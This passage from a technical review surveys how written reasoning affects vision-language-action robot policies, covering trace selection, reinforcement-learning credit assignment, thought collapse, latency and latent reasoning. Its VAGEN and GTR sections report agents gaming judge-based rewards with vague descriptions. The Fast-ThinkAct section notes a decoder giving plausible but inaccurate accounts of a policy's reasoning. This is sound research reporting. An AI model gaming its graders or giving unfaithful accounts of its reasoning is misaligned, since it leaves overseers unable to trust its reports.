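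The method starts with fully annotated demonstrations and randomly deletes fields from the traces, each with a probability of 20% in the robot-arm tests. One model then learns two tasks from these partly deleted traces. It learns to write a trace Z and then an action A from only the context C (the image and the instruction). It also learns to write a trace that explains the demonstrated action when given both the context and that action. The probabilities for the two tasks are p(Z, A | C) and q(Z | C, A).

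For each demonstration, the model draws several explanations from q, and each gets a weight:

w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A)

The method picks one explanation at random, in proportion to the weights, and a new policy trains on the traces picked in this way. The weight is easier to understand when its top half is split in two:

w(Z) = p(A | C, Z) × p(Z | C) / q(Z | C, A)

The factor p(A | C, Z) is large if the trace makes the demonstrated action easy to predict. The remaining ratio is small if the model would rarely write this trace without already knowing the action, so the method is less likely to pick explanations that only work in hindsight. If two traces have the same ratio, but the demonstrated action has a probability of 0.6 after the first and 0.2 after the second, the method picks the first three times as often.

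The robot does not move during this selection. "Successful control" here means matching what the human demonstrator did, so the method cannot find movements that would have worked better.

On LIBERO-90, a larger set of LIBERO tasks, a small VLA succeeded in 75.9% of episodes without reasoning, 78.6% with all seven fields and 79.5% with the selected traces. Selection added less than a point to the success rate, but it halved the traces from about 257 tokens to 129. It mostly kept movement phrases, gripper positions and sub-tasks, and kept object lists in only about 20% of traces. Ganai and colleagues also applied the method to the object list alone, so that it chose which objects to mention. Complete lists gave 76.1% success, barely more than no reasoning, while the selected lists gave 80.3%. Naming objects therefore seems to help mainly when the list is limited to the relevant ones.

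Selecting which reasoning fields to include also helped on other machines. In a driving test, the collision rate over three seconds was 0.49% without reasoning, 0.38% with every field and 0.30% with the selected fields. Deleting fields at random was enough to lower it to 0.35%. In path planning for legged and wheeled robots, the score rose from 19.6 with every field to 39.4 with the selected fields, on a scale where 100 matches the expert's path and 0 is a straight line up the image.

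Ganai and colleagues also planted a useless field, subjective remarks about the weather, in the navigation data. The method kept this field less often than any other, but it still appeared in about 37% of traces, down from 50%.

### One reward for many tokens

Supervised training can only teach a policy to imitate. Reinforcement learning can improve the policy further, but written reasoning makes the training harder. The agent may write fifty tokens of reasoning and five of action before the environment returns a single reward, and the training algorithm then has to assign credit to each token.

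In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a LLaVA model with seven billion parameters. The agent writes a short record with a "thoughts" entry followed by an "action" entry. A program reads the action and ignores the rest. If the program finds no legal action, it picks one at random.

The researchers trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. PPO needs to know how probable the agent's action was. The obvious calculation adds up the log-probabilities of everything the agent wrote:

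log π(action) = log p(thought) + log p(action | thought)

In ALFWorld, the thought contributed −20.3 to this sum on average and the action only −0.4. The total therefore reflected the wording of the thought almost entirely, even though the game responds only to the action. Zhai and colleagues scaled the thought down with a factor λ between 0 and 1:

log π(action) ← λ log p(thought) + log p(action | thought)

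With λ = 0.3, the thought's contribution in ALFWorld shrinks to about −6. On a simple number game, training failed when λ was at least 0.7 or at most 0.1. The best values were usually between 0.2 and 0.5.

It is easy to see why a high λ fails, since wording swamps everything else. The failure at low values is more interesting. A log-probability of −0.4 corresponds to a probability of about 67%, and in the card and number games the action's average was 0.0, or practically 100%. Once the thought was on the page, the action was close to settled. If training can barely change the thoughts, it has little left to change. (The same image could still have led to both.)

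Zhai and colleagues then repeated the training without thoughts. The success rates, in percent, are the best that each version reached during training:

| Task | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Move a number to a target by adding or subtracting 1 | 89.4 | 26.9 |
| Make 12 from two cards | 50.0 | 29.9 |
| Make 24 from four cards | 2.3 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.7 | 16.3 |

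Writing thoughts made a large difference in the two easier arithmetic games and none in blackjack, where luck limits what any player can achieve. In ALFWorld, the advantage was about five percentage points. The model scored 17.7% there before reinforcement learning, so even with thoughts it didn't learn much.

### Thought collapse

Both versions failed at the game of making 24. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the agent's thoughts during this game. As training went on, the agent began writing "I should append '10' to the current formula" whatever the cards were, and it then played a 10 even when that was wrong.

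Wei and colleagues describe a failure they call thought collapse, in which the agent's thoughts quickly lose their variety, stop describing the current situation and lead to invalid actions. It happened in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and training for twice as long didn't fix it.

They attribute the collapse to the reward, which depends only on the action. Making a formula that equals 24 can take more than ten moves, so the agent hardly ever succeeds, and its reasoning drifts without correction. Collapse was rare in the easier card games, where rewards come sooner.

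Their remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement, uses a second model as a corrector. At every step GPT-4o compares the agent's thought with the image and rewrites it if it contains a mistake. The agent then trains on the sum of two losses:

loss = L_PPO(state, action) + L_SFT(state, corrected thought)

The loss L_PPO trains the agent's actions on the game's reward, while the loss L_SFT trains the agent to reproduce the corrected thoughts by supervised fine-tuning. The training data keeps all earlier corrections so that the agent doesn't forget them as training continues.

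Success rates in the game of 24 were:

| Agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the game's reward alone | 2.5 |
| Copying corrected thoughts alone | 11.0 |
| Both | 17.5 |
| The corrector playing by itself | 13.5 |

In a version of ALFWorld with images and no text descriptions, the combined method reached 17%, compared with 4% for reinforcement learning alone.

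Wei and colleagues also tried having a model grade each thought with a number. The agent's average reward rose somewhat, but its success rate didn't. A low grade marks a thought as bad but doesn't provide a better one, and models are good at finding ways to score well without improving. When the researchers gradually phased out the corrections, signs of collapse returned. Training the agent to copy corrected actions as well as thoughts also failed, partly because the corrector sometimes approved an action that didn't match the agent's thought.

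The result depends heavily on the corrector. In the card game, the corrector, GPT-4o, could call a program that lists the formulas that make 24. When Wei and colleagues removed the program, the method stopped working. The result is good evidence that correcting thoughts helps when the corrector can find the answer, but a household robot's corrector would rarely have such a program.

### Rewards for describing and predicting

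A simulator can provide a different kind of check because it records the position of every object. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to reward an agent for accurate text. It first compares five output formats by training a three-billion-parameter model in each with reinforcement learning. The five tasks are two grid puzzles, finding an object in a simulated home, moving blocks and other objects with a robot arm, and writing code that reproduces a picture. In the arm task, the agent chooses commands such as "pick" and supplies the coordinates.

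Scores run from 0 to 1:

| What the agent had to write before acting | Home navigation | Robot arm | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| A description of the current state, then reasoning | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning, then a prediction of the next state | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Description, reasoning and prediction | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
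| The same, with the full training method | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Descriptions helped most in navigation and predictions in handling objects. The scores of zero need some caution, because some of these gaps probably reflect whether training worked at all more than how useful the text was at each step. The untrained model scored 0.24 in home navigation, so training without text made it worse, and an agent that never completes an arm task gets little to learn from. In Sokoban, a grid puzzle about pushing boxes, the agent without text scored 0.57, the same as the one with free reasoning.

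The full method adds a reward at every turn t:

r_t = r_reason + r_format + r_task

r_reason = 0.5 × match(description, true state) + 0.5 × match(prediction, true next state)

Each match is scored between 0 and 1. A language model judges whether the agent's text agrees with the true state from the simulator. An earlier version used an automatic measure of similarity between image and text, but it was not sensitive enough to where things were. Finishing the task earns 10 points.

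The agent earns a format reward, r_format, of 0.5 on each turn that it writes the required sections in the required order. This reward keeps the output readable for the program that extracts the action, and it stops the agent from dropping its reasoning altogether. But the agent gets the same reward even if its description puts the box on the wrong side of the room or has no connection to the action that follows. In Sokoban, where an episode lasts at most three turns, an agent could collect 1.5 points for correctly formatted descriptions that are all wrong.

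The reasoning reward measures accuracy, which the format reward leaves out, but it doesn't measure whether the agent used the text. Wang and colleagues also found that some agents learned to write generic descriptions, vague enough to pass the judge's evaluation in many different states. To counter this, the researchers developed several measures, including a more structured evaluation and a penalty for repetition.

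Their other addition concerns credit. Ordinary PPO in this setting puts the whole reward on the last token of the episode and passes it back one token at a time, so it reaches the early thoughts very faintly. Wang and colleagues first work out how much better each turn went than expected:

A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}, where δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

V_t is an estimate of the reward still to come, γ discounts later rewards, and λ controls how far credit spreads across turns. This λ is unrelated to the λ that scales down thoughts. The algorithm then assigns A_t to the last token of turn t and passes it back through that turn's text. A false description in the second turn directly lowers that turn's credit. The accuracy reward and this method together account for the rise from 0.76 to 0.82.

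Wang and colleagues also varied the form of the descriptions. Coordinates scored slightly higher than ordinary sentences on the arm tasks (0.94 against 0.91) but far lower in Sokoban (0.28 against 0.61). The arm agent's prompt included a list of object positions, whereas the Sokoban agent had to read positions off a picture and often got them wrong. Coordinates in a trace therefore help if the policy can produce them accurately, which qualifies the lesson from Embodied Chain-of-Thought.

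### DeepThinkVLA

Yin, Lin and colleagues (*DeepThinkVLA*, 2025) trained a single robot policy with both annotated demonstrations and reinforcement learning. They started from π0-FAST, a VLA that generates action tokens one at a time, and rebuilt the part that produces its output.

Their annotation pipeline is cheaper than the one for Embodied Chain-of-Thought. It finds frames where the gripper opens or closes, which usually mark the end of a sub-task. A large commercial model writes a short thought and the next sub-goal for only those frames. The researchers then train a small model on the results and use it to annotate the frames in between. This produced 273,465 annotated frames for LIBERO.

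The policy writes its thought one token at a time. The program then appends 70 empty slots, seven values for each of the next ten time steps, and the model fills them all in one pass. Every slot has access to the image, the instruction, the finished thought and all the other slots. Filling the slots together is much faster than writing 70 values one at a time, which matters for reinforcement learning because the policy has to make many attempts.

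After supervised training, the policy attempts each task several times in simulation. Each attempt i earns

R_i = α_s × success + α_f × format

where success and format are each 1 or 0, and the weight α_f is small. Nothing in the reward concerns the content of the thought. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Every token in the attempt, whether thought or movement, receives the same credit A_i. Suppose six of eight attempts succeed and all eight have the correct format, with both weights set to 1. Each success then gets about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If all eight succeed, every attempt gets zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

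An action-only reward led to thought collapse in the game of 24, but there are no signs of it here. Yin and colleagues checked 1,000 thoughts from the trained policy with simple word-matching rules. All but one mentioned an object from the task or scene, and only one was malformed. The policy already succeeded in about 97% of standard episodes before reinforcement learning, so it earned rewards often, and a penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour. Either could explain the difference. The reasoning is still modest, since only 38% of the thoughts explicitly linked the goal or the scene to the next step.

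### Two proposed conditions for useful reasoning

Yin and colleagues argue that written reasoning helps a VLA only under two conditions. The first, which they call decoding alignment, is that the policy generates text in sequence and movements in parallel, because each suits a different method. The second, causal alignment, is that training ties the reasoning to success at the task, because imitation alone teaches the policy only the style of the annotations.

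The evidence for decoding alignment comes from the four standard LIBERO suites. Average success rates are in percent:

| Policy | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, everything in sequence | 85.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised training only | 92.7 | 96.8 |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reinforcement learning | 93.8 | 97.0 |

Adding text lowered π0-FAST's score by about four points and raised DeepThinkVLA's by about four. Yin and colleagues attribute the entire 15.5-point difference between the two text-writing policies to decoding. That is a fair description of the comparison, but the policy with the new decoder scored seven points higher even without text.

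Embodied Chain-of-Thought is a counterexample to decoding alignment as a general rule. It writes its reasoning and actions in a single sequence, and it gained 28 points. The results may differ because OpenVLA writes only seven action tokens at a time, while π0-FAST has to write a whole action chunk after its thought. π0-FAST lost 14 points on LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene can call for different tasks, but its score changed by less than three points on each of the other suites.

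The main test of causal alignment restricts how far the simulated arm's joints can move, so the right plan stays the same but the arm has to carry it out differently. Success fell by about 32 percentage points for both π0-FAST (85.5% to 53.9%) and DeepThinkVLA with supervised training only (96.8% to 64.8%), and by 24 points for DeepThinkVLA after reinforcement learning (97.0% to 72.6%). Yin and colleagues conclude that before reinforcement learning, the reasoning text played no part in adapting to the new limits.

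The data don't support a conclusion this strong. Equal losses don't show that the text was useless. DeepThinkVLA still finished 11 points ahead of π0-FAST, and blanking out the text lowered its score by about four points both before and after reinforcement learning. The joint-limit test also didn't include a version that went through reinforcement learning without text. Practice in the simulator could have made the arm better at coping with restricted joints whether or not the model wrote anything.

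On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees or is told, DeepThinkVLA scored 79.0% before reinforcement learning and 79.1% after it, compared with 61.6% for π0-FAST. Yin and colleagues therefore narrow their claim, requiring causal alignment only where the change affects how the robot must move. Reinforcement learning did help on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder simulation with two arms, raising success from 52.5% to 59.3%.

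On a real two-armed robot, the researchers used only supervised training, because reinforcement learning would have involved many failed grasps and collisions. The robot succeeded in 45% of 60 trials across three tasks. They tested no other policy on the robot, so it isn't known whether the written reasoning helped.

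## How often to think, and what the delay costs

A policy writes its trace one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. In think-then-act order, the robot can't begin its next movement until the policy has finished writing.

Embodied Chain-of-Thought generates about 350 tokens per step. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 4,997 milliseconds per step for such a policy on a single graphics card, or roughly 14 milliseconds per token. At that rate, generating only the seven action tokens would take about a tenth of a second, plus the time to process the image.

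*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which these policies act 0.3 to 0.5 times per second when they write a trace and three to four times per second when they don't. If someone is sliding a bowl across the table at 10 centimetres per second, the bowl moves about 3 centimetres between the camera image and the start of the arm's movement without a trace, and 20 to 33 centimetres with one.

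Writing out reasoning causes less of a slowdown for a policy that generates a whole action chunk at once, as DeepThinkVLA does. Lu and colleagues report that it slows DeepThinkVLA by a factor of 1.4. In the reasoning policies they trained themselves for a simulated arm and for driving, writing the text still took 53% to 70% of the time per call.

### Plans that go out of date

A text game waits while the agent writes, so the agent's success rate doesn't reflect the delay. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to play versions of Frogger and Snake that advance after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen an action.

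An agent trained with the game paused lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. Sometimes the game cuts off the agent's reasoning before it reaches an action. At other times the agent reasons sensibly, but the board has changed by the time it finishes, which Schneider and colleagues call the stale state problem.

They then changed the training one step at a time. These are the rewards in Snake, on the kinds of task used in training:

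| Training (each row adds to the one above) | 200 tokens per update | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the agent | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game runs in real time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations appear in the middle of a thought | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The game starts slow and speeds up during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

An agent trained to act without writing anything reacts almost instantly, yet the fully trained agent beat it by an average of 33% on familiar tasks across the two games. Thinking can evidently improve performance even under time pressure, if the agent has learned how much thinking it has time for.

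### Reusing the last trace

Duan and colleagues change the order in which the trained model writes, without changing the model itself. Much of an Embodied Chain-of-Thought trace hardly changes from step to step. In 1,110 annotated episodes, an average of only 8.4% of the plan changed between steps.

Their method therefore keeps the last trace. At each new step, the policy rewrites all the fields in parallel, including the action. Each field depends on the new image and on the previous step's version of the fields before it. In the basic version, the robot still waits for the slowest field. An asynchronous version sends out the action as soon as its seven tokens are ready and finishes the text in the background. Both versions keep refreshing the trace throughout the task, without deciding whether to think.

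| Policy | LIBERO success (%) | Time per step (ms) | Real-arm success (%) | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3 | 4,997 | 64.0 | 5,556 |
| Original, with its weights stored at lower precision | 75.3 | 2,180 | 62.2 | 2,437 |
| Fast ECoT | 80.0 | 2,156 | 63.3 | 2,479 |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 77.5 | 686 | 70.0 | 716 |

The gain in speed is clear, but the gain in success is harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues suggest that carrying old reasoning forward smooths out inconsistencies between steps, and the biggest improvement was on LIBERO-Long, from 45% to 69%. But storing the weights at lower precision, which is unrelated to reuse, also added five points on LIBERO. On the real arm, a six-point difference over 180 trials could be due to chance. I read the table as good evidence that reuse does no harm, and weaker evidence that it helps.

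Reuse does make the trace harder to read. In the formula for a think-then-act policy, the action depends on the thought the agent has just written. Here it depends on an older one:

p(action at step t | thought from step t − 1, observation at step t)

A log that prints each action beside the text from the same step would pair the action with text that did not influence it. In the asynchronous version, some fields can also be older than others, so an object list may still give the bowl's old position after the movement phrase has changed. Actions in this version generally depended less on the text, by Duan and colleagues' own measure.

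### Thinking and moving at different rates

Another approach is to have a slow model write the reasoning and a fast one choose the movements. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes a system called AgileThinker that does this in games. One model reasons continuously, and shortly before each game update a second model picks an action using the reasoning written so far, so the agent acts on schedule even if the reasoning is unfinished.

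Schneider and colleagues tested AgileThinker with the agent that had learned in paused games. On unfamiliar tasks, this combination lost 52% of its reward as the pace rose, a much smaller drop than the agent had when working alone. But the combination earned less than the agent alone when there was plenty of time, and both averaged 18% of the available reward.

On a real robot, the slow model's advice can arrive too late. In *OneTwoVLA*, Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025) built a two-model system for comparison, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sent written commands at fixed intervals to a VLA called π0. When an oil bottle slipped out of the gripper, the warning came only after the arm had reached the pouring position. *AgenticCache* (2026) describes a similar risk for agents that plan the next step while carrying out the current one, since they have to plan again if the environment changes in the meantime.

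Lu and colleagues have the policy write while the robot is already moving. On tasks that need memory, the policy first computes an action chunk. As the robot carries it out, the policy notes which sub-task it is attempting and adds the note to a list that it rereads on later calls, for example to keep count of button presses. The delay before each action chunk is

T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

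where the three times are for computing the movement, writing the note and carrying out the movement. If writing takes 0.4 seconds and the movement 0.5, the note adds no delay. If the movement takes only 0.3 seconds, it adds 0.1. This made calls up to 1.7 times faster than in a policy that waited for its text, with matching success.

This is decide-then-explain order. A note can't have caused the movement it accompanies, though it can influence the next one.

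### Thinking only when it seems necessary

At each step, Lin and colleagues' policy, OneTwoVLA, first produces a marker that starts either a passage of reasoning or a movement. It learned when to reason from demonstrations labelled with the moments that call for it, such as the end of a sub-task, an error or an interruption by a person. Between those moments, its latest reasoning stays in its input.

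OneTwoVLA stops the robot for two to three seconds whenever it thinks, but it thinks so rarely that its total time on a long cooking task matched that of π0, which writes no reasoning. Across three long tasks, with 20 trials each, OneTwoVLA succeeded 87% of the time, 30 points more than π0 and 24 more than the two-model system. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing when to think, because no version of OneTwoVLA thought at every step. The two-model system also had other problems, such as sometimes issuing impossible commands like adding green onion when there was none on the table.

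Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, put the choice outside the policy and make it before the first movement. Their program turns the camera image and the instruction into a list of numbers z and compares it with clusters of examples that the policy can handle:

score(z) = min over k of √[(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)]

The score is the distance from z to the centre μ_k of the nearest cluster, scaled by how widely that cluster spreads (Σ_k). A small network converts the score into one of three decisions. The robot acts if the situation is familiar and abstains if it is very unfamiliar. If the situation falls in between, the model writes notes on the objects and sub-goals, and the program adds them to the instruction and computes a new score. If the situation still doesn't count as familiar, the robot abstains.

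The check delays the first movement by 0.52 seconds when the robot acts directly and by 1.61 seconds when it thinks first. On a real arm, successes rose from 40 to 48 out of 90, and the average time per task fell from 171 to 71 seconds.

Most of the time saved came from the robot declining unfamiliar tasks. It declined 25 of the 30 episodes involving the ten least familiar tasks, each of which came up three times. The ordinary policy had averaged 207 seconds on these tasks and nearly always failed. On familiar tasks the time barely changed, from 115 to 109 seconds. Because the check happens only once, it can't respond if a bottle slips halfway through a task.

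When an agent thinks selectively, most of its movements have no stated reason of their own. With OneTwoVLA, an observer can read the last reasoning passage, which the policy is still using, although it describes an earlier moment. With Izzo and colleagues' method, an episode that goes straight to action has no written reasoning at all. That method's score shows how unusual the situation was, but not why the robot moved as it did.

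### Hidden vectors in place of words

A language model represents all information internally as hidden vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Turning these vectors into words discards much of their detail. Several recent policies carry their reasoning forward as vectors instead of words.

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaced about 250 tokens of text with six vectors. Each decision took 805 milliseconds, compared with 5,674 for ThinkAct, a text-writing policy of the same size. Its success rate on LIBERO was 89.7%, compared with ThinkAct's 83.1%. The vectors probably explain little of that gain, because Fast-ThinkAct's teacher model, which writes text, scored 88.5%.

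*MPCoT* (2026) compares hidden and written reasoning using the same trained model. Hidden reasoning took 38 milliseconds, and a written thought of only about 20 tokens took 135 milliseconds. Success on chains of five tasks in a robot simulation was nearly equal, at 89.4% and 88.4%. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) also moves the visual part of the reasoning into hidden vectors.

Hidden reasoning can also go on too long. In *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), going from five rounds of reasoning to ten raised the time from 156 to 267 milliseconds without improving success on LIBERO (98.2% with five rounds, 98.1% with ten). A learned gate that stops the reasoning once the model seems certain reached 98.3% in about 145 milliseconds. The gate usually allowed at most two rounds for simple reaching and at least five for complex handling.

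In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that the coarseness of text is a bigger problem than its speed. A sentence about the next sub-task may cover many action chunks and give little guidance for the current one. Their policy instead produces up to two thought vectors before each chunk of 16 movements. During training, a second copy of the model must also predict the correct movements from the same compressed vectors, which discourages the model from encoding information in a way that only one copy can use.

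On LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks, this policy scored 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, the VLA it builds on. It scored 60.6% without the thought vectors but with the new movement decoder, so the vectors and their associated training account for a little over half of the gain. Average sub-task success rose from 49% to 69% on a two-armed robot running the policy ten times per second, and from 59% to 75% on a mobile robot running it twice per second.

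Wu and colleagues plot the vectors as a path on a two-dimensional chart instead of decoding them into text. When someone threw a pair of green socks from the left of the table to the right mid-task, the path moved towards the region for socks on the right. That suggests the policy's internal state had updated to reflect the socks' new position, but the chart doesn't show the policy's reasons, and Wu and colleagues describe similar plots as "diagnostic rather than mechanistic proofs".

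### Whether a decoded vector is an explanation

Fast-ThinkAct has a decoder called the verbalizer, a small language model that turns the six vectors into sentences. The verbalizer is optional after training, and the robot moves the same way without it.

The verbalizer learns from the teacher. For each training example, the teacher writes several traces, and a reward identifies the best (τ⁺) and the worst (τ⁻). The verbalizer first practises reproducing the best trace from the vectors. Huang and colleagues then freeze it and train the policy to produce vectors z that increase

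log [p(τ⁺ | z) / p(τ⁺)] − log [p(τ⁻ | z) / p(τ⁻)]

Each ratio compares the probability the verbalizer gives a trace with the vectors to the probability it gives without them. Stock phrases that the verbalizer could have guessed therefore don't raise the ratio, and the vectors have to carry information that separates good reasoning from bad. This information seems to help the robot somewhat, since average success on three sets of robot tasks fell from 68.2% to 66.9% without this part of the training.

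This is a reason to take the decoded text seriously, but it is far from enough to make the text an explanation of the robot's movement. The verbalizer learns to produce text from the teacher, which is a separate model, and the formula doesn't include the robot's movement. The part of the policy that moves the arm works from internal states at further positions, where the model predicts a path, and doesn't use the six vectors directly.

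One decoded sample contains "Hmm" and "Wait, I should also consider", but the six vectors were complete before the verbalizer wrote its first word. Any real revision would have happened earlier, between one vector and the next, and the verbalizer isn't trained to report it.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes gives plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and note that this doesn't affect the robot's movements. That independence is a drawback for anyone supervising the robot, because they can't detect false descriptions from its success rate.

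The decoder is trained to produce text that resembles the teacher's reasoning, so the text doesn't necessarily explain the arm's movement, though it may still be accurate. One test would be to alter the vectors until the text changed from "the left bowl" to "the right bowl", then see whether the arm changed direction too. Huang and colleagues' ablations don't test this because they remove parts of the training instead.

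## Whether the gain comes from writing at run time or from training on reasoning

Suppose an agent's thought is right 80% of the time. After a right thought its action is right 95% of the time, and after a wrong one only 10% of the time. Overall, the action is right with probability

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

With these invented numbers, writing helps an agent that scores 70% when it acts directly and harms one that scores 85%.

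Let q be the probability of a right thought, a and b the probabilities of a right action after a right and a wrong thought, and d the score without writing. Writing pays off when

q > (d − b) / (a − b)

For writing to help, the agent that scores 70% without writing its thoughts needs about 71% of them to be right, and the one that scores 85% needs about 88%. A policy that sometimes acts correctly after a wrong thought needs fewer right thoughts. If it acted correctly after half of its wrong thoughts, its overall score would be 86%, and writing would slightly help even the stronger agent.

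The calculation treats d as fixed, but training a policy to write reasoning might also make it better at acting without writing. Embodied Chain-of-Thought's 28-point gain over OpenVLA could come from training on reasoning or from writing it at run time, because the policy did both. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train a policy on reasoning and then test it without the writing.

### Three explanations and a test for each

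*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) considers three reasons why reasoning might help a robot policy. Chen and Belkhale's group includes several people who worked on Embodied Chain-of-Thought.

One possible explanation is better internal representations. To write down where the carrot is, the network has to locate it, and the part that produces movements can then use that information. Another is an easier learning curriculum. Turning "move left" into a leftward motion is simpler than turning a camera image into one, so the policy could learn the easy step first and build on it. The last is extra computation, since a longer output lets the network do more processing before it acts, whatever the text contains.

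Chen and colleagues designed training variants to isolate each of these:

- In reasoning pre-training, the model first learns only to write reasoning and then only to act.
- In co-training, it learns both at once but from separate examples, so no action ever follows a trace.
- In reasoning dropout, the trace comes before the action as usual, but each training example loses a random number of its fields, from none to all of them.
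- Scaffolding is the same as dropout, except that the model only reads the traces and gets no training in writing them.
- In the thinking-token variant, between 50 and 350 full stops replace the reasoning.

The first three policies test the effect on representations, the scaffolding policy tests the curriculum, and the thinking-token policy tests extra computation. None of them writes any reasoning at run time, though the thinking-token policy still receives its full stops.

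The main comparison used MiniVLA, a policy with one billion parameters, on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90. Chen and colleagues also made two harder versions of the benchmark, one with objects outside their usual positions and one that added unrelated objects as well. Each policy played 13,500 episodes, which puts the standard error of the average at about 0.4 points. Success rates are in percent:

| Training | Standard | Objects moved | Moved, with extra objects | Average |
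|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 82.0 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 67.4 |
| Full reasoning, written at run time | 90.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning dropout | 89.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| Reasoning pre-training | 87.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 72.8 |
| Scaffolding | 84.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| Co-training | 84.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| 100 thinking tokens | 79.5 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 63.9 |

Almost all of the gain on this benchmark came from training. Full reasoning raised the average by 9.2 points, and the dropout policy raised it by 9.0 without writing any reasoning at run time.

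Adding thinking tokens, which were identical full stops, made the policy worse, and using 200 or 300 of them was no better. This is evidence against the extra-computation explanation, at least for a model this small. But Chen and colleagues point out that full stops, unlike real reasoning, can't hold an intermediate result for later tokens to use, so the result doesn't completely rule the explanation out.

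Dropout and scaffolding differ only in whether the policy learns to write the reasoning, and learning to write it added six points. Co-training also teaches the policy to write reasoning, but never shows it reasoning and actions together, and it gained only two points. Training seems to help more when the policy both learns to write reasoning and sees it together with actions than when it does only one of these.

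But pre-training also keeps reasoning and action apart, and it gained more than five points. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained network learns a poor link between images and actions before its reasoning is good enough to help. A pre-trained network already has the useful features when it starts learning to act. They didn't test this directly. The 100,000 extra training steps in pre-training probably don't explain its better result, since some of the other policies scored nearly the same after half their usual training.

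### Where writing still helped

The results on a real arm were different. Chen and colleagues ran 444 trials on a WidowX robot, divided among four versions of OpenVLA trained on the Bridge V2 demonstrations. These are the success rates in percent, overall and for three of the task groups:

| | No reasoning | Pre-training, no writing | Dropout, no writing | Full reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
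| All trials | 50.5 | 69.4 | 60.4 | 77.5 |
| Reach for the ketchup, wrench or mallet | 11.1 | 0 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Put an object on a raised target | 8.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 58.3 |
| Move one object to the left or right of another | 62.5 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |

The last two columns show the original Embodied Chain-of-Thought model with its written reasoning turned off and on. The model can act without writing its reasoning because many frames in its training data happened to lack annotations. With the same weights, writing at run time added 17 points. The standard error of this difference is about six points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

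With its writing turned off, the same policy beat ordinary OpenVLA by ten points, which suggests a benefit but could be due to chance. Pre-training gave a clearer gain of 19 points. The gaps in this policy's training data were not designed, so its results don't show that dropout works badly on real robots. A policy trained with deliberate random omission might have done better.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from LIBERO-90 to task variety. LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, and its plans and object names hardly change, so a policy can learn them completely during training, whereas Bridge V2 has thousands of tasks. When they turned the writing off on Bridge, the arm tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Naming an object's position or a direction of movement might prevent such mistakes. In one case the arm struck a raised platform that it had cleared with writing on.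 The pattern in the table fits this explanation, though each task group had only eight to twelve trials. Writing helped most when the object to reach for was unfamiliar or the target was raised. It did not help with left and right, which are common words in the Bridge instructions.

Based on these results, they recommend full reasoning if a slow robot is acceptable, dropout for a narrow set of tasks, and pre-training for a broad one. Pre-training also works with reasoning data that has no matching robot movements.

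### Other ways of training on reasoning and acting without it

In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to work in three modes, selected by a marker in the input. In "act" mode it acts without writing a thought, in "think" mode it writes a thought first, and in "follow" mode it carries out a detailed instruction from outside, such as "move to the left". Half of the training examples used "think" mode, and a quarter used each of the other two.

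On nine simulated tasks, the policy in "act" mode gained about as much over an ordinary VLA as one that always wrote its thoughts. Mazzaglia and colleagues also report similar performance across the modes and conclude that a main benefit of reasoning data is what the model learns from it. This agrees more with the LIBERO-90 results than with the Bridge trials. The set-up was again fairly narrow, with mostly simple shapes and thoughts that named only the current sub-task and a rough direction.

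A policy may not need to learn to write reasoning to benefit from it. In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026), the training data include a sentence of reasoning for each phase of a movement, and a separate language model turns that sentence into a vector. An extra loss pulls the policy's internal vectors for its actions towards the sentence vector. The component added for this is used only in training, not to produce the robot's movements. In a probe of the network, this training roughly doubled how strongly the policy's internal states separated the phases of a movement. This is more direct evidence that reasoning data can change a policy's representations.

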